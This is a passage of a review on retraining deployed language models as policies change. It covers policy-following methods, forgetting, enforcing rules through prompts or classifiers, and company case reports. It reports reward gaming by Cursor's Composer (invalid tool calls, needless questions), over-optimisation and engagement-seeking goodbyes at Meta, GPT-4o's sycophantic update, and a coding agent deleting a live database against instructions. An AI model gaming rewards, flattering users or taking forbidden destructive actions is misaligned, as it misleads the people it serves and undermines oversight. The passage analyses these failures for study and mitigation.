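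Annotators saw unlabelled answers from different versions of the models and chose the one that best followed the new policy. They preferred TRACE to U2A, an older unlearning method that only suppresses unwanted answers, in 81.8% of comparisons, but preferred full retraining on pairs with updated labels to TRACE in 68.2%. On a second, synthetic dataset, TRACE beat U2A in 85.3% of comparisons and lost to full retraining in 74.6%. The conference version still reports the 81.8% win rate over U2A, but its project page wrongly describes it as the share of the gap to full retraining that TRACE closed.

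The 68.2% is hard to interpret too. The paper presents full retraining as a stand-in for paying people to label everything again, but in the code that Sen Sharma and colleagues released, GPT-4o relabels the old pairs for this baseline as well. The result therefore doesn't measure how TRACE compares with fresh expert judgements. *The Realignment Problem* also contradicts itself about the test. It says TRACE moved a model from the new policy back to the old one, but annotators were asked to pick the answer that best followed the new policy.

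When GPT-4o scored the answers instead, TRACE compared more favorably with ordinary preference training. With 20,000 pairs, 70.7% of the answers from a Llama model trained with TRACE complied with the new policy, compared with 52.2% after a simpler use of DPO on GPT-4o's labels. With 5,000 pairs, TRACE reached 55.9%. Much of the improvement came from sorting the pairs. When the researchers skipped sorting and applied the punish loss to every pair, compliance fell from 70.7% to 58.1%. In another test, flipping 20% of the sorting labels cut compliance from 70.2% to 61.5%.

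By those figures, about three in ten answers still break the new policy. GPT-4o also did both the sorting and the scoring, so if it misread the policy, the scores would not reveal the error. In attacks that wrapped a forbidden request in a fictional story, models trained with TRACE complied 27.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% for U2A and 11.3% after full retraining. The bank could use TRACE to find old pairs that conflict with its rule, but releasing a model based on these results would be unwise.

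### Training a model to act as if it had read the policy

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) needs no old pairs. The researchers observe that a model often behaves better with a policy in its prompt, and they use this better behaviour to train the same model to act that way without the policy.

To begin with, a strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would lead to violations. The model in training answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The method then scores the request by how far the two answers differ:

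score = average log-probability of the answer written without the policy − average log-probability of the answer written with it

Both averages are per token and are calculated using the model without the policy. A high score means the model would be very unlikely, without the policy, to give the answer it gives when given the policy. Training uses only the highest-scoring requests. At the bank, a question about opening hours would score near zero, while a message from a customer in arrears would score high if the assistant still tended to offer loans.

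The model without the policy, called the student, now writes new answers to these requests. At each token, the method compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of a teacher, a copy of the model that sees the same unfinished answer plus the policy. Training minimises

loss = sum over tokens of KL(student without the policy, teacher with the policy)

Suppose the student has generated "You could" and only two continuations are possible. The student assigns a 60% probability to the one that leads to a loan offer, and the teacher assigns it 1%. The KL divergence is then about 2.1. If training lowers the student's probability to 5%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. This direction of the divergence mainly penalises the student for favouring continuations that are unlikely under the teacher. The teacher also changes during training because it is a slow-moving average of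 the student's recent versions.

The researchers compared the result with leaving the policy in the prompt. The unsafe rates below are averages over four sets of harmful requests. The other figures are the share of harmless but alarming-looking questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that the model answered in full.

| Model | Measure | Original | Policy in prompt | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
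| Llama 3.2 3B | Unsafe answers | 19.3% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| | Harmless questions answered | 92.0% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsafe answers | 31.5% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| | Harmless questions answered | 94.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Unsafe answers | 23.9% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| | Harmless questions answered | 96.4% | 82.4% | 90.4% |

Training beat prompting on both measures for every model. It did cause some needless refusals, but fewer than the prompt did.

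Nearly all the difference in the averages came from two of the four sets, which contained jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a model into breaking its rules. On one of these, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's unsafe rate fell from 61.0% to 43.2% with the prompt and to 15.4% with training. The other two sets contained plain harmful requests, on which the model was already unsafe only 2.2% and 0.6% of the time. The prompt reduced these rates to 0.3% and 0.4%, and training reduced them to zero. Most customers who have missed a payment aren't trying to trick anyone, so for the bank a prompt may work nearly as well as training.

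Larger models may also need the training less. Training beat prompting by 12.3 points on the smaller Qwen model but by only 4.5 on the larger one, because the larger model followed the written policy much better. When prompted, the larger model made no fewer needless refusals than the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues ran a separate test on financial rules, which is closer to the bank's situation. GPT-4o rated the model's original answers to harmful financial requests 4.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. PolicyAlign lowered the average to 2.2, which is a large improvement but means that some answers were still harmful. The model's score on questions about company accounts did not change, and the model still answered 99.3% of harmless financial questions.

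PolicyAlign trains the student on the teacher's interpretation of the policy. If the teacher treats "We can look at a loan once you have caught up" as acceptable, the student will too, without a compliance officer having reviewed the sentence. All the tests used single messages and a clear policy. Neither PolicyAlign nor TRACE uses new human judgements, so their success is not evidence that companies need an expert-led loop. If anything, it suggests experts could spend less time labelling and more time writing the policy and checking the results.

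### Forgetting and the retention term

A language model stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so adjusting them for one task can make the model worse at another. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, sorts the usual remedies into three types. A company can mix old examples into the new training, which directly counters forgetting but means storing data that users may want deleted. It can penalise changes that would disturb earlier learning, which needs no stored conversations. Or it can freeze the old weights and train the new behaviour into a small added module, which protects old abilities well but makes it harder for the model to combine old and new knowledge.

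TRACE's keep loss combines the first two, since it uses old examples to penalise change. When the researchers trained a model without it, compliance with the new policy rose slightly, from 70.7% to 71.5%, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.2% to 64.1%.

With the term in place, scores on school mathematics stayed level, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 81.4% to 78.2%. The term only measures changes on the kept pairs, which in this experiment were conversations about safety. The bank's kept pairs should therefore include ordinary questions about overdrafts, lost cards and standing orders, as well as old pairs about debt.

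The training method matters as well. Wu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate safe answers written by another model, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 53.4% to 40.4%, compared with 54.2% after training with PolicyAlign. A model that trains on its own answers probably has to change less, because it would already have written most of each answer. Sencar and colleagues repeated all of the later training with the new material mixed in, which took more computation but barely changed general test scores.

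Knowledge tests can miss a more worrying side effect. Rules sometimes become looser, and a company may then want its model to stop refusing a certain kind of request. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, collected a model's refusals on one subject and trained it to make them less likely, with essentially the same loss that TRACE uses to punish answers. They then checked whether it still refused improper requests on other subjects. These are the results for Mistral 7B after it unlearned refusals in a category the researchers call safety:

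| Subject | Refusals before | After unlearning | After unlearning with refusals on other subjects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Medical and legal advice | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |

Although nobody had trained the model to change its behaviour on bias, it stopped refusing more than half the requests it used to refuse. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 59.1% to 58.0%, so a release test of general knowledge alone would have passed the model.

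Adding examples of refusals on the other subjects restored the behaviour fully for cybersecurity but only partly for bias. The damage also depended on the target. When the same model unlearned refusals about cybersecurity, refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64%, but those on bias hardly changed. Mushtaq and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of safety requests overlaps with those of most other subjects, while its representation of cybersecurity requests overlaps mainly with that of safety. This fits the pattern, but with only two targets it is weak evidence at best. A company that relaxes one rule should therefore test refusals on subjects that seem unrelated to it.

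### Keeping rules outside the weights

These side effects are one reason to keep the rule in the system prompt or a filter, which the bank can change within a day, instead of training it into the weights. The filter can be a classifier, a model that reads the rule and checks each message or answer against it. If a regulator asks what rule the assistant was following on 3 March, the bank can produce the dated text, whereas nobody can read a rule off a model's weights. The bank can also withdraw a written rule easily. Withdrawing a trained one would require training again or restoring an older version of the model, which would lose everything learned since that version.

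But a model can ignore a rule written in its prompt. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls relying on such rules "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She recommends ordinary software controls wherever a rule is precise enough, and models only for inherently vague rules, such as a ban on flattery. She borrows a design from computer security in which one component stores the rules, another decides whether an action breaks them, and a third blocks actions that do. The company can then update the rules without changing the rest of the application.

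Software can enforce the precise part of the bank's rule. Account records show who has missed a payment, so the software can stop the assistant from opening a loan application for those customers, however they phrase the request. The vague part, deciding whether a sentence suggests borrowing, requires a model. Baracaldo acknowledges that training makes a model more reliable, but she considers a trained model one layer of protection that needs others around it. She also advises against having a model check itself, because an input that fools the model may also fool its check.

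*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a demanding test of classifiers that read rules. The researchers used GPT-5 to extract rules from 17 real laws, draft laws and guidelines, then had language models write examples in 13 language settings that followed or broke those rules. They gave each rule and the text to be checked to two classifiers, their own BabelGuard-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. BabelGuard caught 99% of plainly worded requests that broke a rule and 97% of disguised ones, while OpenAI's model caught 94% and 72%.

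Checking answers was much harder. BabelGuard caught 49% of the answers that broke a rule and OpenAI's model caught 44%, though neither flagged any acceptable answers. The researchers deliberately wrote answers close to the borderline, so a filter would probably miss fewer in ordinary use. But the bank's filter has to check answers, and it might let through a borderline sentence about a future loan.

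| | Rule in the prompt | Classifier that reads the rule | Rule trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to change | A day | A day | A training run and a release gate |
| Main result | Unsafe answers fell from 31.5% to 19.3% (Qwen2.5 7B) | Missed about half of borderline bad answers | Unsafe answers fell from 31.5% to 7.0% (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| Effect on harmless use | 85.2% of questions answered, down from 94.4% | No false alarms on answers, up to 27% on requests | 88.8% of questions answered, down from 94.4% |
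| Record of the rule | Dated text | Dated text and logged decisions | Only test results |
| Withdrawal | Delete the text | Delete the rule | Retrain or restore an older version |
| Main danger | Jailbreaks | Borderline answers | Changes to unrelated behaviour |

The evidence favours training where people try to get round a rule, or where a long prompt makes the model refuse too much. It favours prompts and classifiers for rules that are new, apply in only one country or may soon change. A company can combine these methods, and the bank should keep its sentence and filter even after retraining. None of these experiments measured how well a trained model does with the policy still in its prompt, although a cautious company would probably run it that way.

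### Invented rules and real ones

The models in the training experiments had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers chose or invented the rule changes. None of them retrained a model because a law had changed and then checked whether it obeyed the new law. Zhao and colleagues come closest by using real legal texts, but they point out that agreement with an extracted rule doesn't establish that a company meets its legal obligations. People who checked a sample of the paper's examples agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

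Real rules also often apply only to some users, so a trained model would have to learn whom a rule applies to as well as what it forbids. PolicyAlign's tests with harmless questions cover part of this, but they don't include cases where the same question needs different answers for different users.

The training experiments with TRACE and PolicyAlign also made only one change each, whereas continuous RLHF would change an assistant repeatedly. BabelGuard's training simulated a series of updates, adding new rules while trying to preserve performance on earlier ones, but BabelGuard is a classifier and doesn't have to hold a conversation. TRACE lost about three points on a test of everyday reasoning in a single update, even with its retention term switched on. If every quarterly retraining caused the same loss, the total would be more than twelve points in a year.

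## Reports from systems retrained on production traffic

A few companies have published accounts of models they retrained on real use. Meta's account covers fifteen versions, enough to see whether losses from each update accumulate. These companies are describing their own products, and several leave out details an outsider would need to check the results.

### How Meta retrains its AI characters

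In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie and colleagues describe the model behind Meta's AI characters. Users write a character's name, traits and instructions, and other people can chat with it. The team wanted to increase engagement, meaning how often people came back and how much they chatted. They made seven versions of the model before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by March 2025, three to six weeks apart. The reward models did poorly on each new batch of preference pairs.

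Each round starts with conversations from the currently deployed version. Software removes those that fail privacy or safety checks, groups the rest by meaning and drops near-duplicates. It then adjusts the mix so that opening turns make up at least 10% of the sample, because first impressions matter, and no character supplies more than 3%.

The team also looked for difficult prompts by having the model answer each prompt several times and picking the prompts with the most varied reward scores. They found this more reliable than the common method of picking prompts where the model's answers score lowest. Long conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so the common method picked four times too many role-play and romantic chats.

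Trained annotators then choose the more engaging of two answers and mark needless refusals and stock phrases. In separate sessions, they try to provoke a character into breaking its instructions, and write a better reply if both answers break them. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was 71.0% accurate on pairs where all three agreed, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on such pairs. When the test used single labels, however, training seemed to improve accuracy very little. A company can therefore save money by having one person label each training pair, but it needs several people to label each test pair.

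Meta also trained models to predict user signals, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. After version 12 failed, the team used these predictions only to help select answers for the model to imitate, not in the reward for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a character's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so rewarding thumbs-ups would discourage questions. Users also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

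Before releasing each version, the team runs public benchmarks, safety tests and checks for faults such as a preachy tone. It also calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model prefers the new version's answer to the old version's. The team keeps the test conversations out of training. It then runs a week-long A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one.

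### Eight releases and one failure

The A/B tests measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all (depth). The table shows the change in each, along with the win rates on conversations from the public and on internal ones from staff and contractors.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
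|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
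| 15 | March 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, though not the same seven. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 raised both by more than chance could easily explain. Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9's entire gain in breadth, about 1.7%, came from its new ability to make pictures on request. Version 10 began to send pictures unasked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement in that version.

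Version 12 is a clear case of over-optimisation. The reward model scored Version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of public conversations, the highest rate of any version, but on only 43.7% of internal ones. Depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers the reward model could not score reliably. It then set 65% as the maximum win rate and 60% as the ideal.

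The ceiling doesn't separate good versions from bad ones very well. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed under it, but in their own results version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on public conversations, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well. The internal win rate looks more useful, since the three versions with the lowest rates (12, 8 and 15) also had the three weakest results for breadth. Eight versions are too few to settle this, but a company could calculate both win rates before release and investigate any large gap.

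### Repairs, fresh prompts and lost abilities

Meta's characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and sometimes added unrequested translations. The reward model also scored English answers to Hindi prompts too highly, so its scores could not have revealed the problem. The team collected failures from production traffic, made example answers and preference pairs from them, and gathered more pairs to correct the reward model. On a set of hard cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

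This is close to what the bank would do about its loan offers, and it worked well on the hard cases. The improvement was less complete on Meta's general measure of whether replies match the user's language. For Hindi, the match rate rose from 62% in version 13 to 86% in version 15, which left about one reply in seven in the wrong language. The team used example answers as well as preference pairs, so the pairs may not account for all of the improvement.

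Another test supports collecting fresh data. The team trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Input drift may not be the reason, because each prompt is an unfinished conversation that includes the character's earlier replies. The two sets therefore differed in what the model had written as well as in what users had asked.

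The new version can also pick up old patterns from those earlier replies. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis used by the model in training still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 within 120 training steps, because it copied the style of the conversations it was continuing. Meta now cleans up such patterns in the prompts as well as in the reward.

Training for social chat made the model worse at mathematics and programming. Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta started from, scored 68.0% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 86.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH and 66.6% on MBPP. Between versions 7 and 14, the MATH score rose to 58.7%, the MBPP score fell to 55.8%, and the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, rose from 79.5% to 84.5%.

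So losses did not simply add up from one update to the next, as they might have if every update had done as much damage as the one in the TRACE experiment. Meta seems to have trained each version from Llama 3.1 again, with general training data mixed in, which would stop most damage from carrying over. An ability can still decline for months when the company cares mainly about something else, as the programming score did.

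A few of Meta's measures are closer to alignment. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, but most of that gain came from ordinary development before the public launch, since the share had already reached 7.5% in version 7. Needless refusals to the public fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. This drop is better evidence for retraining after release, although the report's main text gives much lower figures for the same measure.

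### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models much faster. Its agent Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code for a developer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. It collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests before release. This closely resembles continuous RLHF, but the rewards come from users' behaviour instead of experts' preference pairs. The frequent updates keep the data on-policy or nearly so, which reduces the risk of over-optimisation.

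In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size, test length or margin of error. The shorter delays alone could have made some users less dissatisfied.

An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests code as the developer types, and its reward is easier to follow. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, then

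expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. After training with a more complex version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. By those figures, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

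Cursor intended Tab to stay silent when it was unsure, but Composer avoided penalties in ways Cursor did not want. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of answers with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

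Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation. A simulation gives the model a higher score for the trick, whereas users who need working code will object, so each trick "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

Cursor's own examples give this argument little support. Developers may well have noticed the broken requests, but Cursor was throwing those examples away, so developers' reactions could not affect the reward. The team credits its monitoring with catching the needless questions and does not mention complaints. Both tricks also worked because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and the argument assumes that it does.

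### When users reward the trick

Meta tested a case in which users' reactions did not match the quality of answers. Users of its general assistant can put a heart on an answer, and they do so for about one answer in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each. The helpfulness figures below are scores from a separate reward model.

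| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts to warm farewells, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. Safety scores also fell. Hearts still rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 answers, so a company watching only that number would have thought the training had worked. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers.

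Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. But a response that is likely to get a heart is not necessarily a good one, and the predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues recommend using it in a release gate only alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

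A simulation suggests that users' reactions are a more reliable training signal when unclear ones are ignored. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. A second model judged success from the users' reactions. In a shopping task, where users could see what they had got, one version of this second model counted polite remarks from users who had given up as approval, and three of the five runs collapsed. A stricter version ignored reactions without a clear verdict and kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks.

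In a customer service task, customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. This supports a narrower version of Cursor's argument, in which users can expose a failure if they can see the result and the company reads their reactions correctly.

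### Many signals at once

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, tried to avoid such tricks by combining many signals. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what users would do next, such as express an insight, complain or come back within a week. They had the chatbot write alternatives to its lowest-scoring replies in real conversations, then made preference pairs from the best and worst candidates without expert labelling.

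The team first tried different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding only agreement with the chatbot increased predicted return visits 95% as much as rewarding a mix of 26 predictions. But users wrote shorter messages and showed less insight. Signs of distress also fell, which the researchers attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages instead encouraged users to dwell on their troubles. The 26-part mix raised positive feelings but did not clearly change distress.

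Slingshot then ran a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who came back after a week was 2.60 percentage points higher with the new model, and users expressed more insight and positive feeling. They also agreed with the chatbot more, which could reflect better replies or more flattery. The team did not measure depression symptoms, because surveys burden users and many people drop out, so the test doesn't show whether the new model was better for users' mental health.

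### Support staff who label as they work

Airbnb's customer support system has people between the model and the customer. The model drafts replies, and a member of staff decides what to send. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot in which 40 support staff labelled the drafts as part of their normal work. They provided four kinds of label:

- which of two drafts was better, and by how much
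- whether they would use the draft, and why
- whether the documents the system had retrieved were relevant
- what information was missing

The staff labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day per person, and stayed as productive as colleagues who did no labelling. Airbnb retrained both the models that find documents and the one that writes replies. It compared the results with those from its older process, in which people used spreadsheets and other separate tools to label logged and simulated cases.

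| Measure | Before retraining | Older labelling process | Labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness score (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with documents cited by staff | 9.7% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| Correct replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Staff preferred the retrained system's replies in 60.1% of comparisons and the old system's in 33.3%, and they used its drafts 4.5% more. Updates now take weeks, down from three months under the older process. However, the older process achieved more than half of the improvement in helpfulness. The test cases also came from the live workflow, which favours models trained on labels from the same source. The pilot was short and in English only.

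Airbnb's results suggest that relying on preference pairs alone is risky. Training on drafts that staff had rated clearly better raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the overlap with the documents staff cited from 12.3% to 10.9%. When Airbnb kept only the pairs in which staff had also chosen to use the better draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and the overlap was 13.7%. The bank could similarly ask its compliance officers which answer is better and whether they would send it to a customer.

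The label for missing information can show that the fault lies outside the model's weights. Reviewers agreed with this label 76.5% of the time when staff filled it in during the case and 63.9% when they did it afterwards. Timing made little difference for the other three labels, so staff could fill those in after replying to the customer.

*Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a bug-finding model for programmers. Coworkers who tried an early version complained that it kept flagging correct code because it had not looked up a definition. The developers realised that the model had no efficient tool for looking up definitions, which more preference pairs would not have provided, so they added one and retrained the model to use it.

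Airbnb also found that training on a mix of old and new labels worked better than training on new labels alone. The mix made the top search results 8% more precise on older cases and 4% more precise on recent ones.

### What the tests leave out

| System | Source of judgement | Time per update | Measure of success | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters | Annotators, with some user signals | Three to six weeks | Regularity and amount of use | Over-optimisation in version 12 |
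| Cursor's Composer | Developers' behaviour | As little as five hours | Edits kept, complaints, speed | Broken tool requests, needless questions |
| Airbnb support | Support staff | Weeks | Helpfulness, correctness, drafts used | Worse citations from preference pairs alone |
| Meta's assistant | Hearts, with helpfulness and safety rewards | One test | Hearts | Needless goodbyes, lower helpfulness |
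| Ash | Predicted user behaviour | One test | Return visits, signs of progress | Flattery and less disclosure, in simulation |

Most of these companies measured whether people used or liked the product. Airbnb's check for correct replies, which included following company rules, comes closest to measuring alignment. A character that flattered its users could raise both of Meta's engagement measures while behaving in ways that California will soon require companies to prevent when the user is a child.

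An A/B test can also favour the worse model, because users adapt to what they get. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new model's excellent first drafts encourage people to try harder requests, so in the next round its overall success rate is 72.2%, compared with 83.3% for the old model. By the same logic, a model could improve its results by steering people towards easy requests. A company can guard against this by running both models on the same prompts and reporting results for each type of task.

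Another weakness is that the tests were short. Meta's lasted one week each, and Slingshot's lasted three weeks. In the shopping simulation, training with the stricter reader of reactions looked excellent for two weeks. But the reader accepted few attempts as training examples, and by day 60 the models had declined to the level of models that judged their own work. These models were very small, so larger ones may not decline in the same way, but Meta's and Slingshot's tests were too short to show whether they do.

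Above all, these tests don't compare a model that a company keeps retraining with one it leaves alone. Meta's control group received the current version, which was usually a few weeks old. If every gain in breadth had lasted, the eight releases would have raised it by about 21% in total, but Meta doesn't report testing version 15 against version 7. Its results also don't show whether version 7 got worse while it was in use.

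Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, has come closest to making the missing comparison. It uses a language model to suggest searches and updates the model every day with rewards based on predicted clicks. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-day A/B test of the daily updates, which consistently raised the rate at which people clicked on suggestions. But shoppers' interests change quickly, and clicks are a poor measure of alignment. The updated model had also received more training in total, which may explain part of the gain.

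The bank could test whether it needed to retrain the model by giving a small group of customers the old weights, with the new rule in the system prompt and a filter on the answers, and giving everyone else the retrained model with the same prompt and filter. The old model would need these safeguards because the bank could not let it offer forbidden loans to any customer. Every month, compliance officers would judge samples from both groups without knowing which model wrote them. If the old model did just as well after six months, the bank would not have needed to retrain it for that rule.

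## Case reports: a harmful update, hidden shortcuts and an expert-led repair

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and released a version that flattered people, reinforced their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, it published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in formal tests and an A/B test.

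### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, it tests many small training changes separately and then combines the promising ones in a single model. Candidate changes for the April update included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

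Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose training maximises

score = primary reward + 0.5 × thumbs reward

and a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer gets 1.0 from the primary reward and 0.2 from the thumbs reward. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 1.10 to 1.05. Now suppose that memory lets the model flatter this user more personally, which raises the flattering answer's thumbs reward to 1.2. The flattering answer now wins by 1.20 to 1.10. Without the thumbs reward, the better-aimed flattery would have gained nothing, so separate tests of the two changes would have found no fault in either. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases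 but had no evidence of a general effect.

OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The company's written policy, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery, so this was not standard drift.

The A/B test also looked good. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. These measures overlap with the new reward, so the good result mainly showed that training had increased what it rewarded, as with the hearts on Meta's assistant.

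Only the expert testers, staff who know the Model Spec well and chat with each new model before release, noticed signs of a problem. Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried about its tone and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive figures and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave ChatGPT's user count as 500 million a week.

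Two steps of the loop failed. OpenAI turned users' thumbs-up ratings into a reward, whereas at the bank a compliance officer reviews customers' ratings before they can affect the model's weights. OpenAI's release gate then failed to stop the resulting update. The gate's failure matters more, because any company that retrains often will sometimes choose a bad reward and needs a gate that can catch it.

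OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its pre-release checks and to treat faults such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release. It said it would do so on testers' judgement alone, even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and to announce even subtle updates. It said it would give users' long-term satisfaction heavy weight in the reward. That should help with advice people later regret, but it still relies on users to recognise a bad answer.

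A model's behaviour may now be enough to stop its release. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* links to a 2026 story with a headline about OpenAI cancelling its next model because it couldn't be trusted to follow the rules. A fault that serious is easier to act on than a vague sense that a chatbot has become too agreeable.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but untested, and the company called it an early assessment. OpenAI gave no figures for flattery before and after the update, and it did not describe retraining the model without the thumbs reward to see whether the flattery disappeared.

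### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, a controlled experiment had tested this kind of reward and produced much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model answered messages, another language model playing the users rated the answers thumbs up or down, and training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The retrained model then started the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from individually rated answers rather than preference pairs. This amounts to continuous retraining on user signals with no expert and no release gate.

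The researchers built four settings from about 128,000 opening prompts:
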